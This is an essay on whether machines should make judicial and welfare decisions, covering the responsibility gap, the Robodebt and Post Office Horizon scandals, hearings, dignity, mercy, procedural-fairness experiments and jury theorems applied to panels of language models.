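Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly blame. The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers.
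3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Therefore neither of them can fairly take the blame for what it does.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift monitors the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its behaviour. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will approach the best possible average waiting time. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some errors. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

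The third step doesn't apply to every system a court might use. A points table never changes by itself, and a court could insist on a language model that stays fixed between updates and test each version before using it. The court would then know how often the model makes mistakes, but not which defendants it will misjudge. Matthias anticipated this appeal to testing and rejected it, because a good success rate doesn't guarantee that any given decision is right.

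He was correct about the individual decision, but people can also be responsible for taking a risk. Someone who lets off fireworks in a dry forest can't predict which tree will catch fire, but we still blame them for the fire. A court that knows its program wrongly jails 5 defendants in every 100 has chosen to run that risk, so those who deployed the program should answer for it. But if the program is much better than the magistrates it replaced, the choice may have been a good one. In that case nobody is to blame for the shoplifter's three weeks in jail, just as nobody is to blame when a careful human judge makes an honest mistake.

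Under strict liability, an institution must compensate people for harm it causes, whether or not it was at fault, so victims in such cases don't have to identify who was to blame. The rule also gives the institution a financial reason to make fewer mistakes. If an agency's program makes 200 wrong decisions a year and each costs the agency $3,000 in compensation, a fix that prevents half of them could save up to $300,000 a year.

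This works only if somebody can identify the wrong decisions. A benefits agency can check a debt against payslips. In a bail case, a clerical error like the one in the shoplifter's file can come to light, but if the program overestimated her risk, nobody will know. Mistaken releases are much easier to see. A court that had to pay for every visible error would therefore have an incentive to jail more people, unless it also paid everyone it jailed before trial and later failed to convict.

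Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the lack of anyone to blame is only one of several responsibility gaps, and that neither law nor technology alone can close them. They also think such gaps can appear for organisational reasons in systems that don't learn. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good example, because it relied on little more than simple division.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an increasingly automated process to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

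Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Unless the person supplied better information, the system spread that sum evenly over the period. Consider a woman who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$13,000 in all, and then loses her job and draws benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. The system divides A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as if she had earned A$500 in every one of those fortnights. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), her supposed debt is:

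$$13 \times 0.5 \times (500 - 100) = 2{,}600$$

She would owe A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty that the scheme added to debts, without having been overpaid at all.

Human Services, the department that ran Robodebt, had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it had previously treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Its letters omitted the compliance team's phone number to push people online. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to average most people's incomes by default.

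Many people could have stopped this. In late 2014 lawyers at a second department, Social Services, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, was told in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation, and he agreed that officials should work on it. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. Ministers could have asked what had happened to the legal problem, but they approved the plan as part of a package they expected to save A$1.7 billion.

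The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 after many press reports of false debts. Social Services gave him new advice that supported averaging, but did not give him the advice from 2014. When he pressed for the older advice, officials provided it with a false account of how the process had since changed. He left the legal question out of his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, although that assurance came largely from their own departments.

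Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. In 431 cases it was not satisfied that averaging proved the debt, while in 114 it accepted the method, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Human Services corrected the individual cases it lost but kept using averaging. It didn't appeal against those rulings, though an appeal might have produced one that was harder to ignore. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients could hardly learn of them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling.

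In August 2018 outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the departments never had the advice finalised. The government conceded only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

The victims eventually had the errors corrected and got some compensation, and the Royal Commission made officials answer in public, but there has been little punishment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, that one official had intentionally misled Social Services before the Cabinet decision and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, and it didn't refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott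 Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The scheme took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

Robodebt is weak evidence for Matthias's gap, since the system did what its designers intended and lawyers had identified the flaw before it started. A supporter of machine decisions can fairly say that people designed the system, hid its defects and ignored the tribunal. But automation mattered too, because the expected savings depended on removing the staff who would have asked an employer when the woman had actually worked.

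### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

In Britain, a rule of evidence made a faulty computer system even harder to challenge. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in branches run by mostly self-employed subpostmasters. Bugs made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and over 15 years it prosecuted 736 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office inquiry must examine rule on IT evidence*. Hyde (2026) writes in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that many went to prison or lost their homes, and at least seven people killed themselves.

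English law used to require anyone who relied on a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this rule. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

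In theory, the presumption that computers are reliable is weak. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it didn't. Mason says in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for raising such a doubt is low in principle.

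Paul Marshall, who represented the subpostmaster Seema Misra in a later appeal, describes her trial in *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*. The prosecution taunted her for being unable to name a specific fault in her terminal. All she could show was that her accounts didn't balance, and the jury convicted her of theft. The Post Office knew that its Horizon software had bugs that a branch operator couldn't see, but kept this from the court. Marshall blames the legal presumption that computers work correctly on two false beliefs, that operators can usually see a computer's errors and that operators cause most of those errors.

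A defendant before a machine court could be in a worse position than Misra. If the court presumed that its own program was working, she would have to find a fault in the program that judged her, and the court, which would have the most to lose if she found one, would hold the evidence. This risk is plausible, since Solicitors Journal mentions revelations that the courts service in England and Wales had covered up a software bug that made evidence disappear.

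But human judges and juries, not Horizon, convicted the defendants, and Marshall blames judges' poor understanding of computer evidence as well as the presumption. Going back to the old rule would be expensive, because so many criminal cases now involve digital records and prosecutors can't bring an engineer to court for every text message. A narrower reform would require whoever controls a system to disclose its known bugs and error logs before relying on it. The presumption was still in force in February 2026, when a member of the House of Lords asked what had come of the ministry's 2025 review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

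Parliament quashed most of the convictions together in 2024. By the end of September 2026 the state had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Hyde describes the claims process as slow and adversarial, and says legal costs and litigation funders took a large part of some settlements. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office had earlier spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters in court, and that a police investigation was still under way in June 2026. The government is the Post Office's only shareholder, so taxpayers paid for both the court fight and the compensation.

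### How accountable judges are

Critics of machine judges sometimes hold them to a standard of accountability that human judges don't meet. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who was told that she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth years later and sued, but the US Supreme Court held in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that the judge was immune from being sued. The US Senate also rarely removes federal judges, and by 2025 it had removed only eight in its history.

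Judges have this immunity for a good reason. Meliniotis quotes an English ruling of 1827, which says that it keeps them "free in thought and independent in judgment". A judge who could lose her house over a bail decision would probably jail too many people. A state that replaced its magistrates with software could make the court liable for mistakes without putting any judge under that pressure, but it would still have to stop managers from adjusting the program to avoid claims. If it did, the shoplifter might well find it easier to get compensation from a machine court than from today's courts.

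Errors could also be easier to correct, because investigators can rerun an algorithm. If a bail program had misread a code and treated every hospital stay as an unexcused absence, technicians could fix the error, rerun all the old cases and list everyone affected. If a magistrate had ignored hospital letters for ten years, nobody would have such a list. In Robodebt, for example, one method had produced the false debts, so the government could cancel them together once it admitted that the method was wrong.

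An audit of this kind requires the court to keep the exact version of the program, its settings and its inputs in each case. This is simple for a points table but harder for a commercial language model, which may give different answers to the same question and which its developer may withdraw after a year or two. Outsiders also need access. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Nearly three years later, the Australian MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

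Access to an algorithm helps only if someone wants to check it. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand, yet the scheme ran for four years. Machines are easier to audit than judges, which is a real advantage, but this leads to accountability only when an independent body can carry out the audit and force the institution to act on it.

### Vendors and whoever sets the objective

An institution that buys its decisions from a company may be unable to give an auditor access even if it wants to. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, argues that private businesses are designing AI justice for profit, that nobody can examine their closed systems on appeal, and that a company could secretly adjust a system if it disliked the results. Meliniotis adds that each human judge has to disclose conflicts of interest, while nobody can properly inspect the values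 a developer has built into a shared system.

Mystal's objection is strong against a closed product, like the risk tool in *Loomis*, but governments don't have to buy closed products. A court could run a model on its own computers, or refuse any contract that doesn't give it the code, the right to test each update and a promise to pay for faults. It would have the most bargaining power before it dismissed its magistrates, because afterwards it might have nobody else to hear cases if it fell out with its supplier.

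Public ownership would deal with most of this, but not with the power of whoever chooses the system's objective. Ministers, not an outside company, set the aim of Robodebt. They wanted savings, and officials built a process to find them. The same could happen in a bail court through a change to one number. Suppose a program decides 100,000 cases a year and jails everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. If 4% of defendants have a risk between 25% and 30%, lowering the threshold to 25% would jail 4,000 more people a year. An official who wanted that result from human magistrates would have to get the law changed or persuade each magistrate, and some would refuse.

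Supporters of algorithms can answer that a threshold is written down, so a legislature or a higher court could find and remove it. This is a good reply if the threshold is public and changing it requires a recorded decision. A federal judge who detains one person must already sign an order giving reasons, and it would be odd to require less of an official who detains 4,000 people by changing a threshold.

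## Being heard and judged by another person

An official who changes a threshold can jail thousands of people without meeting any of them. The shoplifter might object to this even if the new threshold was right and the official took full responsibility for it. She may object because nobody let her explain herself first, because she feels the court treated her as a number, or because she thinks only someone who could be in her place should judge her. A good human judge addresses all three complaints at once, so they are easy to confuse, but a machine court might address one and not the others.

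### A hearing that can change the decision

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the classic account of what hearings are for in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He argued that a court guarantees the people affected a chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments. Impartiality alone doesn't make a court, because the judge at a livestock fair is also impartial but doesn't have to listen to anyone's arguments about a cow. A judge who sleeps through a lawyer's argument has therefore failed at the job, while a voter who falls asleep during a political broadcast has done nothing very wrong.

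Fuller inferred that a court's decision must be rationally defensible, because a hearing would be a farce if the court made no attempt to decide rationally. It seems to follow that something unable to respond to reasons can't run a court. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, conclude that automated adjudication would therefore be an oxymoron only to the extent that machines can't respond to reason.

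The Public Safety Assessment is a points table with no row for a hospital letter, so if a court made its scores binding, nothing a shoplifter said about such a letter would change the result. A language model can read the letter and reach a different decision because of it, and a court can check whether the letter made a difference by running the case with and without it.

Even if the machine court reaches the same outcome as the human one, it may have ignored what the shoplifter said and happened to be right. But if the two courts would also have agreed had she said something different, her words affect the outcome equally in both, and Fuller's argument gives her little reason to complain. His argument rules out machines that can't take an argument into account, including most risk tools now in use, but it doesn't require a human judge.

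Fuller's argument also doesn't apply to every public decision a machine might make. He thought courts were bad at what he called polycentric tasks, in which each choice changes all the others. He imagined a socialist state whose courts set every price. A higher price for aluminium would affect the demand for dozens of steels and plastics, and no court could give everyone affected a meaningful chance to argue. He thought managers or contracts should handle such tasks. Anyone who objects to a machine running the economy therefore needs a different argument.

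### Respect for a particular person

A hearing may also matter because of what it expresses. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, thinks that law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, develops a related idea into an argument against machine decisions in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

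1. People are entitled to recognition respect, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect due to someone simply as a moral agent.
2. When a decision can change someone's life, and the decision maker has special duties towards her, as a judge has towards a defendant, this respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision. A person must endorse it for this individual, knowing what it will mean for her.
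3. AI can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and the shared vulnerability that can lead to compassion.
4. Leaving such a decision to AI therefore denies the person respect, even when the decision is correct.

Susienka says the loss would remain even if the AI always agreed with human experts. If both courts jail the shoplifter, only in the human court has someone had to face her and choose to do it. Having a clerk read out the machine's decision doesn't change this, because the clerk only reports it.

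Susienka objects that statistical judgements treat people as data points. She writes that she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me", and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This goes too far, because a judge who worries that a woman who missed court last year will miss it again is also relying on how people like her tend to behave. It's hard to see how anyone could predict her behaviour otherwise. The woman can fairly demand that the court look for facts specific to her, such as a hospital stay that explains why she missed court. A machine that reads the whole file may do that better than a judge who has only five minutes.

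The claim about moral weight is stronger. Susienka sees no reason to expect that AI systems will become capable of recognising people in her sense. Even if they did, she adds, people might still be wrong to hand over the task, because an AI lacks the obligations that people have to one another. This makes her second premise the important one. A supporter of machine courts could accept that somebody must bear the moral weight and say that the legislature does so when it adopts the machine. Susienka would reply that responsibility can be spread so thinly that nobody feels it. That is convincing for a life sentence, one of her examples. It would be odd to insist on the same for a parking fine, but she limits her argument to high-stakes decisions.

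### A judge who could be the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement on grounds of democratic equality, which are meant to hold even when machines make better decisions. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, so that judge and judged could always swap places. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who thinks "that could have been me" is taking part in self-government, which a machine cannot do because it can never be a defendant. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for mach ​ine judges when machines can also stand trial.

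The machine court fails the role-reversibility test however good its decisions are, but it isn't clear how many human courts pass. A magistrate with a comfortable salary is unlikely ever to face a shoplifting charge. The Indiana judge who approved a 15-year-old girl's sterilisation could never have been in her position. Courts try children, who can't become judges, and in the United States a foreigner can face a jury on which no foreigner may sit. Role-reversibility gives a poor defendant very little if it requires only that police could in theory arrest the judge. If it requires a real risk that the judge will end up in the defendant's place, many human judges don't qualify.

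Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks machines can't decide for the right reasons, but he doubts this objection to them. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), he argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. It could therefore be necessary only while people do the judging. One such end might be to stop judges from being careless with other people's freedom when their own is not at risk. A machine court could serve that end through the legislators who choose the threshold, since they can be arrested like anyone else. This seems a good reply as long as they face the same system, but it would fail if they could pay for a private hearing before a human.

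This reply is weaker if swapping places matters for its own sake. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it makes judgement an act of self-government, and a law that subjects legislators to the machine's judgement doesn't make the machine one of the people governing themselves. It is harder to say whether the shoplifter should care about this when she gets the same result, though she would probably care more if that result were jail.

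### Mercy and rules of leniency

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that people who could be in the defendant's place find it easier to show mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026), a summary of Brennan-Marquez's February 2026 lecture, makes the more cautious claim that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice, because mercy is undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it.

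The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *Mercy* (2003), defines mercy as a form of charity towards wrongdoers that justifies punishing them less than they deserve. On this definition, a bail court can't show the shoplifter mercy, because nobody has convicted her yet. Suppose a court later convicts her and gives her ten days in jail, although the rule for her offence is 30. The court shows mercy if she deserves the 30 days and it shortens them out of concern for her, perhaps because she has just learned that she is dying. If it shortens them because the jail is full, it is only saving space. If it shortens them because she was mentally ill when she stole, then she never deserved 30 days, and the court has only corrected a rule that was too blunt for her case.

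Some philosophers and lawyers think that courts would be better off without mercy, and if they are right, a machine's lack of it would be an improvement. Tasioulas describes Ross Harrison's objection that mercy treats like cases differently, and Jeffrie Murphy's paradox that if mercy departs from justice, it must be unjust and therefore a vice. In *Mercy in Context*, Gray (2024) reports the legal scholar Dan Markel's criticisms that mercy treats other offenders unequally and denies voters the legitimate results of democratic decisions. In reply to Markel, Hessick (2026) seriously doubts that equal treatment should be a primary goal of punishment. The sceptics also find some support in the work of the historian Douglas Hay, who argued that the propertied class in eighteenth-century England used mercy to make a brutal criminal code tolerable while reminding everyone who was in charge.

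Tasioulas defends mercy by arguing that it has grounds that can recur from case to case, such as a deprived childhood or sincere repentance, and so isn't a whim. But this defence also makes mercy easier to automate. A legislature could list the grounds, and a program could take a third off the sentence of anyone who meets one. Deciding whether repentance is sincere would be hard, but it is hard for people too. If some grounds permit mercy without requiring it, the program could choose among the eligible offenders by lottery. Hardly anyone would call that mercy, which suggests that people don't value mercy for being unpredictable.

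The program would still lack the right motive. For Tasioulas, leniency is merciful only if it comes from concern for the wrongdoer's plight. The legislators who wrote the rule may have been concerned for offenders in general, but they have never heard of this defendant. A language model could do better than a fixed rule. *Mercy in Context* describes Martha Nussbaum's view that a merciful judge considers a defendant's whole life, much as a sympathetic reader follows a character in a novel, and a model can fluently write an account of a life in that way. Whether it would be showing mercy or imitating it depends on whether it cares about the defendant, and nobody knows how to establish that.

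In the equal-outcomes case, the shoplifter serves ten days either way, but in the human court somebody took pity on her. Some people would treasure that and others would hate it. Huq points out that nobody is entitled to mercy, so she can't complain that the machine denied her a right. At most, she could claim a right to a judge capable of mercy.

Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law, argued in 2007 that mercy brings in concerns from outside the criminal law, so a merciful judge steps beyond her legal role. For a machine to show this kind of mercy, its designers would have to let it set aside the law whenever an offender's situation seemed to call for it. Many people who would trust a judge with that power would be alarmed to see a court's software use it.

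### Answering to fellow citizens

Duff's broader view of criminal trials also bears on machine judges. He thinks a trial both establishes who did what and calls a person to answer to her fellow citizens for a wrong that concerns all of them. She may deny the charge, offer a defence or admit her guilt, and if she is convicted, the community is telling her that it condemns what she did. This explains why courts don't try people who are too ill to understand the charge, even when the evidence against them is overwhelming. The defendant's understanding would matter much less if trials were only for establishing facts.

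The judge doesn't have to be the one who calls a defendant to account, because prosecutors bring the charge in the public's name, under laws that the public's representatives made. So a machine might be able to hold a trial even though it isn't a fellow citizen and the defendant can't answer to it. A letter can convey someone's condemnation although the paper understands nothing, and a machine's verdict might convey the community's in the same way.

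This works better for the verdict than for the defendant's answer. Suppose the shoplifter took baby milk and argues that it wasn't wrong, or says she is ashamed. In either case she is addressing people who might change their minds or accept her apology. A machine could record what she said and adjust the sentence, but no fellow citizen would have heard her. A court could have a few citizens listen after the machine had decided, but she might reasonably find this insulting if they couldn't change anything.

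Duff's view covers criminal trials but not bail hearings or benefit claims, so it supports human judgement in only a fairly small part of what judges and officials do. Many criminal cases don't fit it well either. Most American convictions follow a guilty plea, often after a bargain between lawyers, and the automatic online convictions in England and Wales involve no court at all. This could be a reason to stop worrying about machine trials or to hold more trials before human judges.

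### Why people accept decisions they dislike

The psychologist Tom Tyler has done much of the best-known research on how defendants feel about their treatment. In 1984 he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and a year later he interviewed about half of them again. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law. Their view of these authorities seemed to depend more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. Because people were reporting their own behaviour, the study is weaker evidence of what they do than of what they think.

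Later studies looked at what makes a procedure seem fair. According to Chen and colleagues, the factors include a chance to speak and an open justification for the decision. People tend to rate a procedure as fairer when they can speak, even if their words have little influence on the result, but only if they feel someone has listened.

A hearing can therefore satisfy people without meeting Fuller's standard. Defendants may feel more fairly treated after speaking to a judge who has already decided, but the hearing is still a farce. The same could happen with a machine designed to seem attentive. Chen and colleagues worry about long hearings that change nothing and soothing but untrue explanations. This is one reason public acceptance can't settle whether a court has the right to decide.

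### Experiments with robot judges

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people regard machine judges as less fair. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, with quotas to match the US population, and gave each of them one short story in which a man called John Smith loses his case. In one story John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera. In another he asks for bail after the police find marijuana in his car, and in a third he awaits sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her bank.

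The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could work out how each factor had affected the decision. They described both decision makers as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. The average effects on the fairness rating were:

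| Change to the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow how the decision came about | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together added about 0.58 points, almost exactly the amount lost by using an algorithm instead of a human judge. A machine court that offered both therefore scored about as well as a human court that offered neither, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting".

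But human courts can hold hearings too. In the second experiment, the human's average rating rose from 4.59 without a hearing to 4.95 with one, while the algorithm's rose from 4.08 to 4.30. The gap went from 0.52 to about 0.65, an increase that could be due to chance. So a hearing made the algorithm seem fairer but didn't help it catch up with a human who also held one. Most people would presumably still rate the human court as fairer in the equal-outcomes case, where both courts follow the same procedure. Using hearings to offset the algorithm's disadvantage is more useful where the state currently gives people no hearing.

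The researchers estimate that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. The belief that the decision maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and the belief that John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2.0%. If this is right, the gap should shrink as machines build up a good record, which would count against the idea that people mainly want another human to listen to them. The gap was also not clearly larger for manslaughter than for a smudged camera lens, although one might expect people to want a human most when the decision involves blame.

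These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers admit they can't test. The four factors also account for only about 71% of the gap, so plain discomfort with being judged by a machine could still explain a good part of it. The stories also favoured the algorithm by saying that a hearing let it evaluate John's "credibility and emotions", an ability many critics deny it has. The participants were reading about John and faced no risk of jail themselves.

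Even so, the experiments count against a prediction by Mohammad Owais Farooqui, a law professor at the University of Sharjah. In *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026), he argues that even a correct AI judge would score badly on measures of procedural justice because it can't really listen or empathise. Chen and colleagues' participants rated the algorithm lower, but they still saw some value in a hearing before it.

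Both experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when most participants had probably never had a long conversation with a machine. People who now talk to chatbots every day might find a hearing by a machine more meaningful, but they might also have learned how confidently a machine can misunderstand them. Repeating the bail experiment with the same wording would show which effect is larger. Farooqui's review finds growing agreement among lawyers that AI should not replace human judges, but lawyers know more about courts than the public does and have more to lose from automation.

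### When human judges don't listen

All three complaints compare machines with a judge who pays attention. In busy American courts, a bail hearing may last only a few minutes. A magistrate who sees 40 defendants in a morning might not hear the shoplifter out, look up from the file or consider what jail would do to her. Susienka says that such decisions shouldn't leave a judge unmoved, so by her standard this magistrate fails to respect the defendant, as does Fuller's sleeping judge. At most, these arguments support improving human hearings, and it is far from certain that any court would pay for it.

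A defender of human judges can answer that a magistrate who doesn't listen is doing the job badly and people can demand better, whereas a machine that feels nothing is working as designed. This difference is real in principle, but it is less comforting to a defendant whose case comes up this week, particularly if the magistrate is prejudiced as well as hurried. She might be worse off with attention from someone who despises her than with none.

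People with that experience may prefer a machine. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, quoted by Chen and colleagues, suggested that law might seem more impartial if computers took over many of the judges' tasks, because some of the public believe that judges can't escape their prejudices or privileged class position. National averages would hide this preference. If 80% of people rated human courts one point higher and 20% rated machine courts one point higher, the average gap would still be 0.6 points in favour of humans, close to what Chen and colleagues found. The 20% might be the people who had spent the most time in court.

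Preferences may also change once machines are in use. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), predict that AI judges would lead both lawyers and the public to care less about "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, and more about "codified justice", which AI can deliver more easily. After 30 years of machine courts, people might find it strange to leave a decision to a human judge's discretion.

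Supporters can't use that future approval to justify the change, because the change would have produced it. But familiarity has also shaped today's preference for human judges, since nobody has grown up with any other kind. Neither preference is independent evidence of what people should want.

A court could let each defendant choose between a human and a machine. This fits the dignity argument fairly well, because the respect is owed to the defendant, who is well placed to say which court offers more of it. It fits role-reversibility and Duff's view of trials much less well, because on those views other citizens also have a stake in who judges, which the defendant can't give up for them. Still, if most people who had already been through a Houston bail hearing chose the machine, that would be better evidence of how human courts treat defendants than ratings from people who had only read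 about John.

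## What people gain from deliberating together

Letting each defendant choose her court would also affect people who aren't on trial. If every accused shoplifter chose the machine, no citizen would sit on a shoplifting jury again, and jurors and the public would lose whatever they gain from juries without anyone having decided to give it up. The same issue arises on a larger scale with appeal panels and legislatures.

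Some defenders of joint deliberation say that groups decide better because they pool what their members know. Others say that discussion lets citizens make their own laws, teaches them to judge from other people's standpoints, trains them for public life, or preserves objections that later turn out to be right. A more accurate machine most directly threatens the claim about pooling knowledge.

### Why a majority can beat its members

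The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, put the pooling claim into mathematical form in 1785. His jury theorem covers votes between two options, one of which is correct, such as convicting or acquitting. Suppose each juror is right with probability $p$, and that whether one juror is right tells us nothing about whether the others are. A majority of three is right if all three jurors are right or exactly two are:

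$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$, the probability that each juror is right, is 0.6, the majority of a three-person jury is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. This rises to about 0.75 with eleven jurors and about 0.98 with 101. But if $p$ is 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability of about 0.35, and adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right.

The theorem assumes that jurors vote independently. If ten jurors copy the eleventh, the verdict is right 60% of the time, as if one person had decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even jurors who never influence each other are not fully independent, because they see the same evidence and a witness who lies convincingly can mislead them all.

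Suppose one case in five has such a witness. Each juror is right 20% of the time in those cases and 70% of the time in the rest, which still averages 60%. A huge jury would get nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the others wrong, so no jury could be right more than 80% of the time.

The theorem doesn't require the voters to be human. A single machine that was right 80% of the time would beat a majority vote of eleven jurors who were each right 60% of the time, and matching the machine would take 17 such jurors. The theorem also doesn't give anyone a right to take part, since it concerns only whether the decision is correct. It doesn't apply to questions with no correct answer, and how much risk justifies jail may be one of them.

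Someone might therefore propose a jury of machines. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on three sets of 1,000 questions about what short texts imply. The models tended to make the same mistakes. A standard formula turns the average correlation between their errors, 0.391 on one set, into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

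On that set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other two sets, the best model beat the panel. The same seems to be true in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%.

Human annotators were more varied than the models, with corresponding figures in Kohli's study of between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison isn't quite neutral, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from what most of 100 people had said. Better models may not close the gap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do.

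This gives human juries a real advantage, but only as a means to accurate decisions, so a sufficiently accurate machine could do without it. The advantage may be a better argument for combining people and machines, since a person could catch a mistake that all nine models make.

### What discussion does to a group

Unlike the jurors in Condorcet's model, real jurors discuss the case before they vote. Discussion can bring out a detail that only one juror noticed, but it can also spread one juror's mistake to the rest.

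*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) provides the best-known evidence against discussion. The researchers ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens. Each person first decided alone how much a defendant should pay in punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer. Groups of six then discussed the case and agreed on a figure. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' private figures, and in 27% of juries the award was at least as high as the highest private figure. The researchers think that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. When people rated how severe the punishment should be instead of choosing a dollar amount, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

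As with prison sentences, nobody knows the correct amount, so a higher award isn't necessarily worse. But discussion also made the awards more erratic, which is much harder to defend. A court would probably give steadier awards by taking the median of six people's private figures than by having the same six people deliberate as a jury.

*Punitive Damages*, a book on the wider research programme, reports that jurors tended to agree in their moral judgements of the defendant's conduct. They seem to have struggled mainly to turn that shared judgement into a number, which a table or a program could do for them.

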